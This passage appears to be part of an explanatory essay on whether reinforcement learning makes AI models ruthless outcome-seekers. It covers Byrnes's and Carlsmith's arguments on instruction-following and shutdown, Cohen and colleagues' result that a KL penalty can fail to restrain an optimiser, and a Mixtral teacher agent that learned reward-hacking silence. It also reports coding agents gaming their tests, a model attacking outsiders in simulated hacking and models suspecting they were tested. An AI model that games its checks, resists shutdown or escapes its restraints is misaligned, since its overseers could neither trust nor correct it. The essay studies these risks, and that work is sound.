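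Small improvements at each step add up over a long task. If RL raises a model's chance of handling each step correctly from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 0.5% to 36%. Each of its actions could still look like something the original model might do, even though the original would almost never produce all 50 in sequence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds new lines of reasoning out of simpler skills.

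Byrnes's claim therefore holds best for short problems of a familiar kind. It is weaker for the long tasks that most concern him, where an agent has to keep working towards a result after things go wrong.

### How much RL do developers use?

Developers have moved quickly towards RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, now works mostly on RL. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026), the coding company Cursor used more computing power on RL for its model Composer 1.5 than was used to pretrain the underlying model.

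Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model learns, though. An agent may write a million tokens on a long task and then find out only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that RL on such tasks yields about a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining. But a little information can change a great deal, as the 4% of tokens showed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* adds that more RL has let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of computing at answer time.

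### A proof that nobody had written

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture in Minsky's thought experiment, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day.

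Earlier that year, Byrnes had told Liron that language models struggle more the further they go beyond what humans have covered, though he admitted some surprise at how far they had come. The proof is strong evidence that a system built on human text need not stay close to human knowledge, because people had looked for one since 1859 and no text contained it.

It doesn't refute his whole argument, because Claude has learned from rewards as well as from text. RL may well have contributed a lot, since proof checkers provide one of its clearest rewards, as AlphaProof showed. A model can also go beyond its training by trying many ideas and keeping the ones that a checker accepts. We can't separate these contributions by looking at the finished proof. We would need to give the same problem to versions of the model from before and after RL.

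Either answer would test Byrnes's view. If imitation was mostly responsible, it can take a system much further than he thought. If RL was mostly responsible, a system can go well beyond human knowledge by searching for outcomes, and he would expect that system to be more ruthless.

The evidence on ruthlessness is mixed. Coding agents trained with programmed rewards often game their tests, and Claude Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders in simulated hacking exercises. Newer Claude models rarely did, though they more often suspected they were being tested. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI, behaviour in conversation mostly improved as RL continued. So far, more RL has not reliably made models more ruthless. What they learn seems to depend heavily on which behaviour gets rewarded and how closely developers check it.

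### Can an AI follow instructions safely without human motives?

Carlsmith's argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* would apply even if RL gave AI systems very strange motives. He thinks developers should aim for AI that follows instructions safely, which he considers easier than giving it perfect goals. He still accepts that a superintelligent system pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would probably create a nearly worthless world.

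The motives that matter most for this are about actions. Someone who refuses to lie on principle won't tell a lie today to avoid telling five next week. Similarly, an AI that follows instructions would obey an order to shut down, even though it couldn't follow any instructions afterwards. If its user told it to make money without breaking the law, it would pursue the money only because it was instructed to. Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply to such an agent, because the theorem assumes that the agent has no objection to interfering with its shutdown button in itself.

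Carlsmith thinks this approach leaves more room for error. Image-recognition systems don't recognize cats the way people do, and altered pictures can fool them, but they can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI's reasons for not seizing power could be unlike a person's and still be reliable enough. Developers can also restrict what the AI is able to do so that it encounters fewer dangerous situations.

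He concedes that the two halves of an instruction can conflict. An AI that must not break the law will find it harder to make money, so a determined one may look for a plan that technically complies. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives to restrain an AI that is smarter than people.

Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks a superintelligent system could care about how it acts as well as what it achieves, but doubts that developers know how to train it to. Another difficulty, raised by a commenter on *Foom & Doom 2*, is that an AI that refuses to commit murder itself might still build a successor that doesn't refuse, whereas an AI that wanted more people to be alive would want its successor to share that goal.

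### Would human-like goals survive?

Another critic, commenting on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, suggests that RL might turn a language model into an agent that pursues outcomes but still has human-like goals, because it started by imitating people.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they build new sciences and industries, as people did. The models would have to keep choosing which new ideas to retain. If they retained whatever seemed right, their errors would pile up. Byrnes argues that they would have to select ideas by their results, and that over the centuries this selection would replace nearly everything they had learned from human text.

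The commenter replied that people also judge ideas by results, but their social instincts could let them do well in the sealed world without becoming ruthless. The commenter suggested that a model might learn similar instincts from human text. Byrnes doubts that a model could learn the process by which people's thinking changes. He thinks it can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate how the person changes during that month well enough to apply the same process to a subject missing from its training.

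The thought experiment shows that human influence could fade, but not how fast. People have selected ideas by their results for thousands of years, and most still care about their friends. But evolution built that care into their brains, where no later discovery could overwrite it, while a model's kindness is stored in the same weights that further training changes. There is more reason to hope this kindness will last if the model's persona is the only part of the network with aims, which remains an open question.

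### Staying close to an imitator

During RL, a penalty usually based on the KL divergence keeps a language model close to its original behaviour. The KL divergence is large when the new model often does things the original would rarely do. This penalty might seem to rule out catastrophes if the original model imitates people and people would never do something catastrophic.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why an RL agent trained to stay close to a model that imitates people might still act in ways people wouldn't. If the model accounts for uncertainty about what people would do in a new situation, it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. RL can then train the agent to take those actions.

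Their theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of how people behave, and gives shorter programs more weight. One program might accurately describe some trustworthy people. A slightly longer one could describe people who behave the same way until some new event happens, then do whatever earns the most reward. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can distinguish them.

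Suppose an imitator weighs different programs that could explain its human data. One program always acts as a human would, and a second does the same until some new event happens, then acts differently. If the second program needs 30 extra bits of instructions, the imitator gives it about a billionth of the weight of the first. Once the event happens, an RL agent can follow the second program for any length of time, and its total KL divergence from the imitator will be at most about 30 bits. More human data rules out only the programs whose triggering event has already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events keep occurring.

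One experiment tested part of this idea with the language model Mixtral. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, the original Mixtral played a student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies were more positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. A fixed KL divergence budget limited how far the agent could depart from the original Mixtral in each conversation. The smaller of the two budgets tested was just large enough for the agent to always do something the original would do once in 22,000 conversations.

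The agents learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too and each silent exchange brought an easy, moderate reward. The first few silent replies used most of the agents' budget for diverging from the original model, since that model also predicts more silence once a conversation has gone quiet. GPT-3.5 rated the original teacher above the agents with the smaller budget in 85% of transcript comparisons. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student like this. An agent can therefore stay close to a model that imitates people and still behave very differently from those people.

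The silence was harmless, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure they predict. Their ideal imitator is also impossible to build, and real models may rule out strange behaviour more firmly than it would. But the result makes Cohen and Hutter's case for the safety of imitators less reassuring, because a pure imitator may be safe on its own and still fail to restrain an optimiser trained to stay close to it.

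Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the restraint. It would keep several plausible explanations of human behaviour and give each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If people would never do something under one of these explanations, the agent can't do it either, and when no action is left it has to ask a person for help. Nobody has found a practical way to build this imitator for a large language model. The imitator would also rule out some of the inhuman but useful strategies that Silver and Sutton hope agents will discover through experience.
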